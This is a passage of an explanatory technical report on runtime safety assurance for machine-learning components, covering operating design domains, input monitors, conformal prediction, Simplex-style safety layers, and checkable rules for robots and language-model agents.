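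The safe operating limits of a process plant differ from an ODD because they apply to quantities inside the equipment, such as the pressure in a vessel. Engineers can calculate the limit from the strength of the steel, an instrument measures the pressure directly, and operators can open a valve to lower it. An ODD mostly describes conditions around the vehicle, such as rain, which the vehicle cannot change, and roadworks, which it may have no instrument to detect. A vessel above its pressure limit may burst, whereas a vehicle in slightly heavier rain than its ODD allows may still drive well, though its makers no longer have evidence that it will.

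*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets operating limits for a driverless parking system by starting from its hazards. The paper lists what the system must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and the conditions that affect each ability, such as rain, lighting and the angle of the sun. A fault tree links these conditions to a collision with a pedestrian. The paper then divides each condition into measured bands, with light rain ending at 0.25 centimetres per hour and heavy rain starting at 0.77. Finally, it fits a decision tree, a set of if-then rules learned from data, to simulated runs and uses the tree to adjust the boundaries between bands.

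The printed rules show why engineers should read such output before using it. For one range of lighting and sun angle, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour, while another admits speeds above about 57 if the rain stays below 1.84 centimetres per hour. In heavier rain at those speeds, the rules admit visibility below about 2,600 metres and exclude better visibility. These rules are only an illustration, but a tree fitted to a limited set of runs can easily fit chance patterns in the data. A learned boundary therefore needs as much checking as a learned component.

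Khlaaf would give general-purpose models such boundaries too, but a language model's operating conditions are harder to measure than rainfall. A simple program can restrict a datasheet service to one manufacturer's documents, but no such program can check that a user's question is routine.

According to ISO, no practical ODD covers everything a vehicle might meet where it operates, so designers need a fallback for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. Under University of York guidance, a vehicle should also detect when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. But ISO 34503 sets no requirements for monitoring those conditions. The vehicle may already be outside its ODD when the fallback begins, and *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) explicitly allows it to operate there temporarily while it carries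 out the fallback.

### The gap between the written domain and the training data

An ODD describes conditions in words and numbers, but what a network can do depends on its training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sets of inputs: those that the ODD allows, those that resemble the training data (called "in distribution"), and those for which the model gives the right answer. The three sets overlap but are not identical, as hypothetical scenes for the vehicle show.

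| Scene | Within the ODD | Like the training data | Distance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car in daylight | Yes | Yes | Right |
| High-decked trailer in daylight | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Horse-drawn carriage in daylight | Yes | No | Right |
| White van against a bright sky | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Ordinary car at night | No | No | Right or wrong |

A check of place, weather and speed would accept both the trailer and the white van. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might catch the trailer, but the van resembles thousands of training pictures and so should not trigger it. The detector might also stop the vehicle needlessly for the carriage.

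Dario and colleagues found a large mismatch between their ODD and LARD, a public dataset for training networks to find the runway in pictures taken during landing. They defined the ODD partly as a cone of approach positions and angles, reaching from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training pictures (64 per cent) lay inside the cone, and they discarded the rest. The ODD allowed any runway with distinctive markings, but the remaining pictures showed only 27 runways, of which they used 22 for training and 5 for adjusting the model.

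The National Academies add that a mismatch can arise when engineers train a network on simulated scenes, as they often must for rare dangers. The mix of cases can also change. A medical imaging network trained on a university hospital's patients may do worse at a veterans' hospital, even if it has seen every condition before, because conditions that were rare in training are common there.

### Checking the stated conditions

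The simplest monitor compares measurements with the written limits. The vehicle can use a clock to check that it is daytime, a satellite receiver and a map to check that the street is permitted, and a rain sensor to check that the rain is light enough. Engineers can verify these rules with conventional methods because the rules are short and have known thresholds.

The monitor can check only what it can measure. For landing, Dario and colleagues compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the ranges that define the approach cone. Their ODD also required clear daylight, with no fog or rain, but the monitor did not check this because the dataset had no record of the weather. Similarly, a monitor on a vehicle without a visibility sensor cannot check for fog.

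### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. In the landing study, Dario and colleagues calculated each picture's brightness, colour saturation, variation in pixel values and number of edges. They fitted a curve to the values of each property in the training pictures and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1 per cent. The monitor rejects a picture if any of the four values falls within the extremes for that property.

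A detector like this can catch darkness, glare and a noisy camera. It would probably miss the high-decked trailer, because a street is about as bright and colourful with a trailer in it as without one. Other detectors are designed to assess the picture's content. An autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to compress pictures and reconstruct them. It does this well for the kinds of pictures in its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the picture is unlike them.

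Some detectors instead compare the distance network's internal values with those the training pictures produced. These may accept the trailer too, if the network never learned to represent the height of a vehicle's deck. Dario and colleagues do not count such methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because an odd internal value may come from an odd picture or from the network misreading an ordinary one.

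### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

A few hundred pictures can give strong evidence that the surroundings have changed, even though each picture alone is weak evidence. SafeML, introduced in 2020, measures how far a set of inputs in service has moved from the training data. One of its measures is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which the values in one set would have to shift to match the other. If three training pictures have brightness values of 40, 50 and 60 and three recent ones have 50, 60 and 70, each value must move by 10, so the distance is 10.

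Random samples of the same streets also differ a little. SafeML therefore draws many random samples from the training data, measures their distances from the full training set and calculates

p = samples at least as far away as the recent inputs ÷ all samples drawn.

A threshold of 0.01 means that the software warns when chance alone would produce a distance that large less than 1 per cent of the time. It will therefore give a false alarm in about one test in a hundred, which would be one every ten seconds on average if the vehicle tested ten times a second.

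This method suits lasting changes, such as a dirty lens, winter light or a move to a new district. It is too slow and coarse for the trailer. A window of 300 pictures covers 30 seconds. A trailer that came into view 2 seconds ago appears in only 20 of those pictures and fills a small part of each. A change in the inputs also does not always cause errors. Autumn leaves change the colours in the pictures, but the network may estimate distances just as well.

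Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, combined SafeML with a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities that is updated as evidence arrives. They simulated a platoon, in which automated cars closely follow a lead car with a human driver. A neural network read speed-limit signs, and SafeML compared the red, green and blue values in each sign's picture with those in training pictures of the class the network had chosen. The Bayesian network combined the result with the car's speed, its distance from the car ahead and the quality of its sensors to estimate the probabilities of six states. These ranged from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", which requires a simpler form of cruise control.

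In one case, the neural network read an 80 speed-limit sign as 120. The car was travelling at 40 kilometres per hour and was a safe distance from the next car, so the other evidence looked normal. SafeML gave a warning, and critical failure became the most probable state at 54.08 per cent. With the same normal readings but no warning, the most probable state was "fully safe" at 42.47 per cent, and the probability of critical failure was 4.07 per cent.

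These figures depend on how much weight the designers gave to a SafeML warning. The Bayesian network also output 54.08 per cent when SafeML raised a false alarm about a correctly read sign, because it received the same evidence. The percentage is therefore not a measured probability that the sign was misread.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues tabulate only ten cases with SafeML and give no detection rate for the whole test set. In the table, SafeML warned about all six misread signs and two of the four correctly read ones. In their text, however, they describe one of the two signs that drew no warning as misread, and conclude that SafeML sometimes misses errors. Some of the warnings may have occurred because they compared one picture at a time with a large pool of training pictures, and a single picture usually has a narrower range of colours than a pool.

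### Estimating the model's own uncertainty

The easiest way to notice that a network may be wrong is to check its confidence score. A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and the software can reject the answer if the highest probability is below a threshold. This catches blurred or ambiguous pictures, but networks often give wrong answers very high probabilities.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the calculation many times with a different random part of the network switched off each time. This makes a repeatable network non-deterministic in order to estimate how uncertain its answer is. If five runs on the same picture give 22, 31, 45, 52 and 60 metres, the spread is so wide that the vehicle should not rely on any of them. An ensemble similarly compares the outputs of several separately trained networks.

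Agreement between the runs is less informative than disagreement. If every version of the network judges distance by where an object blocks the view of the road, five runs on the high-decked trailer may give 44, 45, 45, 45 and 46 metres. The spread is small, but every estimate is wrong. Networks in an ensemble can also share the error, particularly if they were trained on the same images.

The National Academies distinguish two sources of uncertainty because they need different remedies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more training pictures can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information, such as what is behind a parked van, and may require a better sensor or a slower approach. The Academies also ask for calibrated estimates, so that a component's predictions made with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 per cent of the time. Calibration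 takes relatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the conditions the system will operate in.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to set a bound with a known failure rate, however the network works internally. Suppose engineers hold back 999 pictures with known distances and record how far the network overestimates each one, counting underestimates as negative. To get a bound that new overestimates will exceed no more than 1 per cent of the time, they sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th, which might be 4 metres. The software then subtracts 4 metres from every estimate, so if it used to start braking at an estimated 30 metres, it now starts at 34.

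The reasoning depends only on ranks. A new picture brings the number of errors to 1,000. If it is the same kind of picture as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. It exceeds the bound only if it takes one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. For n calibration cases and an error target α, engineers take the k-th smallest error, where

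k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

Stricter targets need more cases. With a target of one in a million, k is larger than n unless the engineers have at least 999,999 cases. The target also applies only to the average failure rate across all the calibration sets they might have collected. For one particular set of 999 independent cases, the true failure rate will usually lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent.

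The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of scene. Suppose the maker extends the ODD to night driving, and night scenes make up 2 per cent of all cases. If the bound fails on half of the night scenes and never by day, the overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 per cent, which still meets the target.

Engineers can fix this by calibrating night scenes separately, using 999 night pictures to set a bound for those scenes. That works for groups that engineers have thought of and that the vehicle can recognise. Nobody would have set a separate bound for high-decked trailers before anyone had noticed the problem with them. The 17-metre overestimate for the trailer would be one of the failures the bound permits, and every estimate during the approach could fail in the same way.

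Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration and operating cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If winter raises the share of night scenes from 2 to 30 per cent, that assumption no longer holds, and the bound in the example fails 15 per cent of the time. Frames from a single drive also contain much less information than the same number of separate cases, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Dario and colleagues avoided a related problem in the landing study by putting all the pictures of any one runway in either the training set or the validation set. The National Academies mention methods that adjust calibration during operation as conditions change, but these can correct an error rate only if the system eventually receives data showing which estimates were wrong.

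### Three monitors on aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors with the same runway detector, a small network called YOLOv5-n that draws a box around the runway. The first monitor checked the approach cone, and the second checked the four properties of the picture. The third compared the detector's internal values with ranges the team had built from correct detections during training, and it rejected any detection whose values fell outside them.

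The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways not used in training. Dario and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the detected and true boxes was at least 70 per cent of the area they covered together. By this strict measure, the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the pictures. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

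| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught nearly half of the errors, but the monitors also rejected 41 per cent of all pictures. The errors they caught made up 9.7 per cent of all pictures, compared with the 8.2 per cent expected from rejecting the same number at random. The pictures that passed all three monitors were only slightly more reliable than the full set, and the monitor of internal values alone improved reliability almost as much while rejecting 11 per cent.

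The test is harsh on the first two monitors because they are not designed to predict errors. A picture taken from outside the approach cone is outside the ODD even if the detector finds the runway. Still, the result shows that being inside the written domain, or resembling the training data in brightness and colour, was a poor guide to whether this detector was right.

Dario and colleagues then damaged the same pictures with noise, fog, excess brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The monitor of picture properties became far more useful, though much of its success came from rejecting almost everything. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6 per cent of pictures and this monitor rejected all of them, while the monitor of internal values caught only 4.7 percentage points of the errors. With the mildest noise, the detector was still right on 68 per cent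 of pictures, but the monitor of picture properties rejected 99.8 per cent of the pictures.

A blur resembling frosted glass was harder to detect. At medium strength, it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6 per cent. The monitor of picture properties rejected 19 per cent of the blurred pictures, the same share as of undamaged ones, and the errors it caught accounted for only 6.0 of the 38.6 percentage points. Blur at this strength evidently left the four properties within their usual ranges.

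The experiment used one small detector, deliberately simple monitors and no real photographs. It also judged each picture alone, whereas an aircraft records a sequence. Its figures are slightly inconsistent. Dario and colleagues report that the detector found 78.1 per cent of the runways, and since each picture contained one runway, it must have been wrong on at least 21.9 per cent of the pictures, not 20.2. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall result. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

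### When the monitor is also a learned component

The National Academies point out that checking the ODD can be circular. They give the example of a system that is allowed to drive only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the vehicle is on a freeway, but the system may rely on computer vision to judge the light and look for fog. If the vision software misses the fog, the vehicle keeps driving outside its ODD without detecting the problem.

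Such a check gives less protection if the two components tend to fail on the same pictures. Suppose that, among foggy pictures, the fog detector misses 5 per cent and the distance network is wrong on 20 per cent. Both fail on 1 per cent of foggy pictures if their errors are independent, but on 5 per cent if the distance network is wrong on every picture the fog detector misses. The rate may well be closer to 5 per cent when both networks use the same camera and learned from similar pictures.

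Testing the fog detector is fairly straightforward. The National Academies recommend collecting examples of every way to leave the operating domain, then choosing a threshold that catches nearly all of them with a tolerable number of false alarms. Independent teams can gather the test data, so that one team's blind spots do not affect both training and testing.

A detector of unfamiliar objects is much harder to test. The Academies call collecting novel examples paradoxical, because engineers who have pictures of an unfamiliar trailer will usually want to train the network on them, and the trailer is then no longer novel. Engineers can hold some examples back and measure how many the detector catches, but the result applies to future unfamiliar objects only if the held-back examples are representative of them. The Academies state that nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

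Some checks avoid this circularity. A clock, a map and a rain gauge do not depend on learning, so engineers can assess them conventionally. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for checking the content of a picture. A learned monitor can still reduce unnoticed errors there, as the monitor of internal values did, but its test score cannot show how it will perform on objects that nobody thought to include in the test. For the trailer, engineers may do better to measure the gap with radar, which has its own failures but does not depend on recognising that the trailer looks unusual.

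## What can a conventional safety layer guarantee?

Measuring the gap to the trailer with radar helps only if the vehicle acts on the radar reading when the camera's estimate is wrong. Engineers can arrange this with a safety layer, a simple, conventionally assured part that can override the learned component. For some hazards, they can prove that the layer keeps the system safe whatever the learned component outputs. The proof covers only hazards that the layer can measure independently and still has time to avert.

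### Two controllers and a switch

Many safety layers follow a design called Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Simplex runs two controllers side by side. As *Certified Control* (2021) explains, one can be complex and hard to verify, such as a neural network, while the other is a simple fallback that engineers build carefully from conservative technology. The engineers define a safe region, which excludes collisions and other unacceptable outcomes, and within it a smaller recovery region, from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The complex controller operates the system until the system is about to leave the recovery region, and then the fallback takes over.

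The US Air Force uses this design to protect pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student who lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The complex controller here was a person, and Auto GCAS needed no information about why the aircraft was diving. Similarly, a safety layer can guard a neural network without anyone understanding the network.

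The standards organisation ASTM calls the general method runtime assurance. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies the method to unmanned aircraft. Four conventionally assured parts surround the unassured "complex function". An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state, a recovery function supplies alternative commands, and a switch passes on exactly one set of commands at a time.

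This arrangement suits a network that its maker keeps retraining, because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers need not verify the layer again when the complex controller changes. They and ASTM both warn against using a layer to make up for a badly designed controller. Simplex also remains in use for lack of a better option. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, builds on it because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

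### The switching rule

A system that has not yet collided with anything may already be unable to avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The layer therefore needs a stricter boundary than "no collision". It uses the safe set, which contains the states from which the fallback can still prevent a collision.

Let x be the current state, u the command from the complex controller, F(x, u) the predicted next state and S the safe set. The layer passes u if F(x, u) is in S, and otherwise sends the fallback's command. If the system starts in S, it can never leave. A command that passes leads to another state in S, and the fallback's command does too, because S contains only states from which the fallback works. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex controller chose u.

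For the vehicle, the safe set contains every state in which

h = d − (vτ + v²/2b) ≥ 0,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and b the braking rate. At 15 metres per second, the bracket is the stopping distance of 30 metres calculated earlier, so h is −2 when the trailer is 28 metres away. The layer cannot take d from the camera, whose estimate of 45 metres would make h positive.

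Suppose the layer instead gets d from an independent ranging sensor accurate to within 2 metres. A reading of 32 metres could mean a true distance of 30, so the layer must brake at 32, whatever the camera's estimate. If the true distance is 34, the vehicle stops 4 metres short. The threshold also changes with speed, unlike the fixed limits of a range check. At 10 metres per second, the stopping distance is 15 metres, so the layer brakes at a reading of 17.

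These figures assume that the sensor measures continuously. If it takes ten readings a second, the vehicle travels 1.5 metres between them. The rule applies to the next state, so the layer must brake at 33.5 metres instead of waiting for a reading that might arrive too late.

### Calculating the safe set

Few systems have a safe set that a formula this simple can describe. For more complicated systems, the layer can simulate the fallback at every step and check that the simulated path ends somewhere safe. Auto GCAS does this by predicting the path of its pull-up manoeuvre and comparing it with a map of the terrain.

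Checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is sound. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) lets an unverified program propose fallback plans. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions. The proof depends on the checking program and its model of the aircraft.

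Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could reach under a range of possible conditions, whereas a single simulated path ignores uncertainty about the brakes or the road. If the vehicle might brake at anything from 3 to 5 metres per second squared, it could stop anywhere from 30 to 45 metres ahead. The safety layer must then allow for 45 metres plus the sensor error. This protects the vehicle on a wet road but makes it stop earlier than necessary on dry roads.

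Simplex switches abruptly from the complex controller to the fallback. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention by limiting how fast h can fall. The usual condition is

dh/dt ≥ −k × h,

where k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. As h approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. The layer changes the network's command as little as it can while meeting this condition.

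For the vehicle, the condition limits acceleration to (k × h − v) ÷ (τ + v/b). The table gives the limit at 15 metres per second with k = 1 per second. For simplicity, the example assumes that the brakes respond at once and uses τ only as a margin.

| True gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 15 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 38 m | 8 m | −2.0 m/s² |
| 34 m | 4 m | −3.1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 m | −4.3 m/s² |

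Passengers would find this more comfortable than full braking at 30 metres, but the layer now starts to restrict the vehicle at 45 metres. A larger k would delay the restriction but make the braking sharper.

### What the guarantee depends on

The layer must have its own reliable data about the state. ASTM allows the recovery function to use only data that the input manager has checked. One of the manager's checks is a range check, which would miss a wrong value that falls within the range. Another compares independently measured quantities and could reveal that the camera and radar disagree about the trailer. The 2-metre error limit applies only to objects that the radar detects. If the radar gets no echo from the trailer, it will not trigger the layer to brake.

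Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system departs significantly from its model. If the layer assumes a dry road but the road is wet, a vehicle that starts braking 30 metres from the trailer hits it at about 9.5 metres per second. The formula also assumes that the trailer is stationary. A trailer rolling towards the vehicle at 2 metres per second would cover 7 metres in the 3.5 seconds the vehicle needs to stop.

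No rule can keep the system safe if it starts outside the safe set. If a crate falls off a lorry 20 metres ahead, h drops at once to −10, and the layer can only reduce the impact speed from 15 to 10 metres per second. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor's input and the end of the recovery, but doing so doesn't protect against hazards that appear inside the stopping distance.

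The fallback must work from whatever state the system is in when the monitor triggers it. ASTM therefore defines coverage as the overlap between the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which a recovery function can deal with it. For example, a radar might measure distances accurately on a steep icy hill, but the hill is outside the layer's coverage because the brakes cannot hold the vehicle there. Designers must ensure that the system operates only within this overlap.

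Finally, the safety layer has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the underlying operating system crashes and stops the safety controller too, that protection is lost. Running the layer on a separate computer avoids this particular failure.

Safety layers can also interfere with each other. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated several spacecraft inspecting another object. They found no failures when a single central layer protected all the spacecraft, but some when each spacecraft had its own layer. Random simulation cannot prove that the central layer never fails, whereas one failure with separate layers is enough to show that individually sound layers do not always keep a group safe.

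### The case for trusting guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that safety should depend as little as possible on learned components. Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that dangerous systems need, so engineers must also understand how a critical component works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for neural networks at present. They would therefore surround a network with "guards", simpler systems that check and override it, and base the strongest safety claims on conventional guards.

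They contrast this with efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. They see value in both approaches and describe a spectrum between them. A design's position on that spectrum depends largely on where its guard gets its information, as four of their designs show.

| Design | Guard's information | What engineers can assure |
|---|---|---|
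| Learned system alone | No guard | No strong claim |
| Guard on the network's commands | The network's own picture of its surroundings | Only that commands are safe if that picture is right |
| Conventional emergency guard | Its own conventional sensing | Protection from the hazards it can sense |
| Both guards | Both sources | The same protection, with fewer emergency interventions |

The approach works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Designers can sometimes change a project to create such a boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it no longer has to recognise other traffic.

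A vehicle on a town street is much harder to guard. A radar-based layer can brake for the trailer, but it cannot detect whether a school bus has its red lights on or a police officer is waving traffic through. A layer that recognised these things would probably need a learned component of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents with human drivers. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions.

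The main objection to relying on guards is that a guard simple enough to verify gives up much of what people want from the system. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, and describe themselves as torn between guards that engineers could assure but that intervene crudely, and AI-based guards that may behave acceptably but that nobody can assure.

One answer is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within its operating envelope, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. The strongest assurance applies only to the shutdown system. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them rare.

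In a vehicle, a second AI system used only for safety could take the middle position. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine that the driving network classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A conventional emergency guard would detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. The middle system would also treat the object as an obstruction, but early enough to change lanes.

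Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of such layers as if the layers failed independently, because some situations are hard for every perception system. They doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened in the Cruise accident.

The layered design depends less on this independence. Suppose the driving network creates a dangerous approach once every 100 hours and the middle system resolves nine in ten of them. The emergency guard then acts once every 1,000 hours. If the middle system resolved none of them, the guard would have to act ten times as often. If engineers made the guard reliable enough for that higher rate, passengers would experience more hard stops but not an unacceptable number of crashes. For hazards that the guard cannot sense, such as the lights on the bus, safety would still depend on the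 two AI systems not failing together.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose using several conventional guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a camera with conventional software could see further ahead on a highway and slow the vehicle earlier. This should make interventions less crude, but another component must recognise the conditions and select the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough to assure, but they have not demonstrated it.

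### Needless interventions

A safety layer that intervenes too often may protect nobody, because its users may switch it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

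The designers also needed to know when the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded that pilots would not regard a pull-up as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. That leaves a window of 1.5 seconds, because a pull-up that began any later would not stop the aircraft from hitting the ground.

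The vehicle's safety layer would interfere with some good driving. Suppose the driving software brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and plans to stop 2 metres behind a queue of cars. When the vehicle has slowed to 7.5 metres per second, it is 11.4 metres from the queue. The layer calculates a stopping distance of 9.4 metres and adds 2 for sensor error, so it brakes hard although nothing is wrong. To avoid this, the software would have to plan to stop 3 metres behind the queue, or 5 metres to allow for a sensor that reads 2 metres short.

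Engineers may be able to prove the layer safe separately from the driving software, but they have to design the two together. Otherwise they may be tempted to weaken the layer, as Uber did when it suppressed hard braking for one second. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the driving software and the fallback. One way to prevent it is to keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear road for several seconds.

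### Fallbacks without an obvious safe state

The vehicle can fall back on braking to a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft might instead fly in a circle known to be clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft might enter an orbit that keeps it away from other spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues accept such repeating paths as safe states if small disturbances don't push the craft off them.

Stopping can also be dangerous for machines on the ground. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns that stopping an industrial robot partway through an action can create new risks. If a robot stops while lowering a heavy part, the part is left hanging, or falls if the gripper opens. Gill-Lakhowal recommends approving in advance how the robot will exit each action, then testing it by withdrawing its permission to continue at random moments and checking whether it follows the approved plan.

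The ASTM standard allows a person to act as the recovery function, but it also requires the function's output to be ready when the monitor selects it. That is hard for someone who has been watching a machine drive. If a person needs 4 seconds to understand the situation and brake, the vehicle covers another 60 metres at 15 metres per second. The layer would have to alert the person 90 metres from the trailer, and in town it would be issuing alerts almost constantly.

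Human takeover is more realistic when the system can first reach a temporary safe state by itself. The Waymo car in Austin had already stopped for the school bus, so its remote assistant had time to answer, though the answer was wrong. Designers therefore need to consider how the vehicle will respond to a wrong answer.

### Monitoring perception directly

Engineers can check whether the network's outputs are consistent over time instead of measuring distance independently. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested this with FAME, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment. FAME turns written safety rules into formulas about how signals may change, then turns those formulas into small monitoring programs. The test used YOLOv4, a network that detects objects in camera images, on a vehicle driving in the CARLA simulator.

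The monitor enforced one rule, which required the network to detect any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of pictures. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed without any sign of trouble in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

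In one run, low sun dazzled the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network failed to detect a pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had been close by and disappeared from the network's output without leaving the area. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the network's computing time.

The detection rate of 93.5 per cent is based on only 31 failures. Its exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 78.6 to 99.2 per cent, so the monitor might miss as many as one failure in five. Yang and Wang also identified failures by checking the network's output against the same rule that the monitor used, which made a high detection rate likely. The rate doesn't measure how many dangerous errors the rule leaves out.

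In both missed failures, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule didn't apply because it covered only objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the network must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. They could check this in a simulator, which records what each object really is, but a vehicle on the road would need another reliable way to recognise the pedestrian. The doubled distance to the trailer would also go undetected, because the network could detect the trailer steadily and with high confidence.

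There were no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang calculate a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 3.6 per cent. The upper end would mean one false alarm in about every 28 runs, which is far too many if each one triggers hard braking. They report no false alarm rate for the 69 difficult runs in which the network did not fail, although rain and glare are likely to cause false alarms. The experiment measured only detection, and a complete safety layer would also need a fallback that could act on the warning in time.

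### Rules for robots and language-model agents

A safety layer can reliably enforce a rule if conventional software can determine whether a command complies. Yang and Wang suggest such rules for other fields but have not tested them. For example, a robot arm's planned path must not enter marked zones, and a trading program's orders over any five minutes must not exceed a set limit. Other rules require interpreting what an object, a sentence or a request means.

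| System | Conventional software can check | Depends on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Whether its path stays outside marked zones | Whether it has picked up the right part |
| Trading program | Whether orders stay within a limit | Whether the orders would mislead other traders |
| Agent that sends email | Whether the recipient is on an approved list | Whether the text reveals something private |
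| Agent that edits a database | Whether a backup exists before a deletion | Whether the user wanted those records deleted |

Rules that software can check may still need good sensors. Enforcing a fixed zone around a robot arm requires only the positions of its joints, but slowing the arm near people requires a sensor that detects them. A light beam across the entrance can do this without machine learning, but the robot then slows whenever anyone enters, even someone well out of reach.

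The switching rule also works for agents if their actions can be reversed. A layer could allow a deletion only after confirming that it can restore the records from a backup. The agent may still delete the wrong records, but the fallback of restoring the backup works from the next state. A sent email has no such fallback, so the layer must check each email before it goes out or hold it for a person to approve. An automatic check for private data would face the same labelling problem as the privacy rule derived earlier with STPA.

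Gill-Lakhowal points out that an action can be safe and still be unauthorised, for instance when a robot continues a harmless movement after a supervisor has withdrawn permission. A safety layer can also block every command without a valid permission. But if a user has validly authorised an agent to "tidy up the project folder", the layer cannot tell from that permission whether the user meant to include the only copy of last year's accounts.

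## How much testing would show that a learned component is safe enough?

A safety layer cannot protect people from a hazard it cannot sense, such as a school bus with its lights flashing. For such hazards, safety depends on how rarely the learned component fails. Engineers can estimate its failure rate by running it and counting failures, but safety standards set limits so low that showing the component meets them may take more time than any project has.

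### The rule of three

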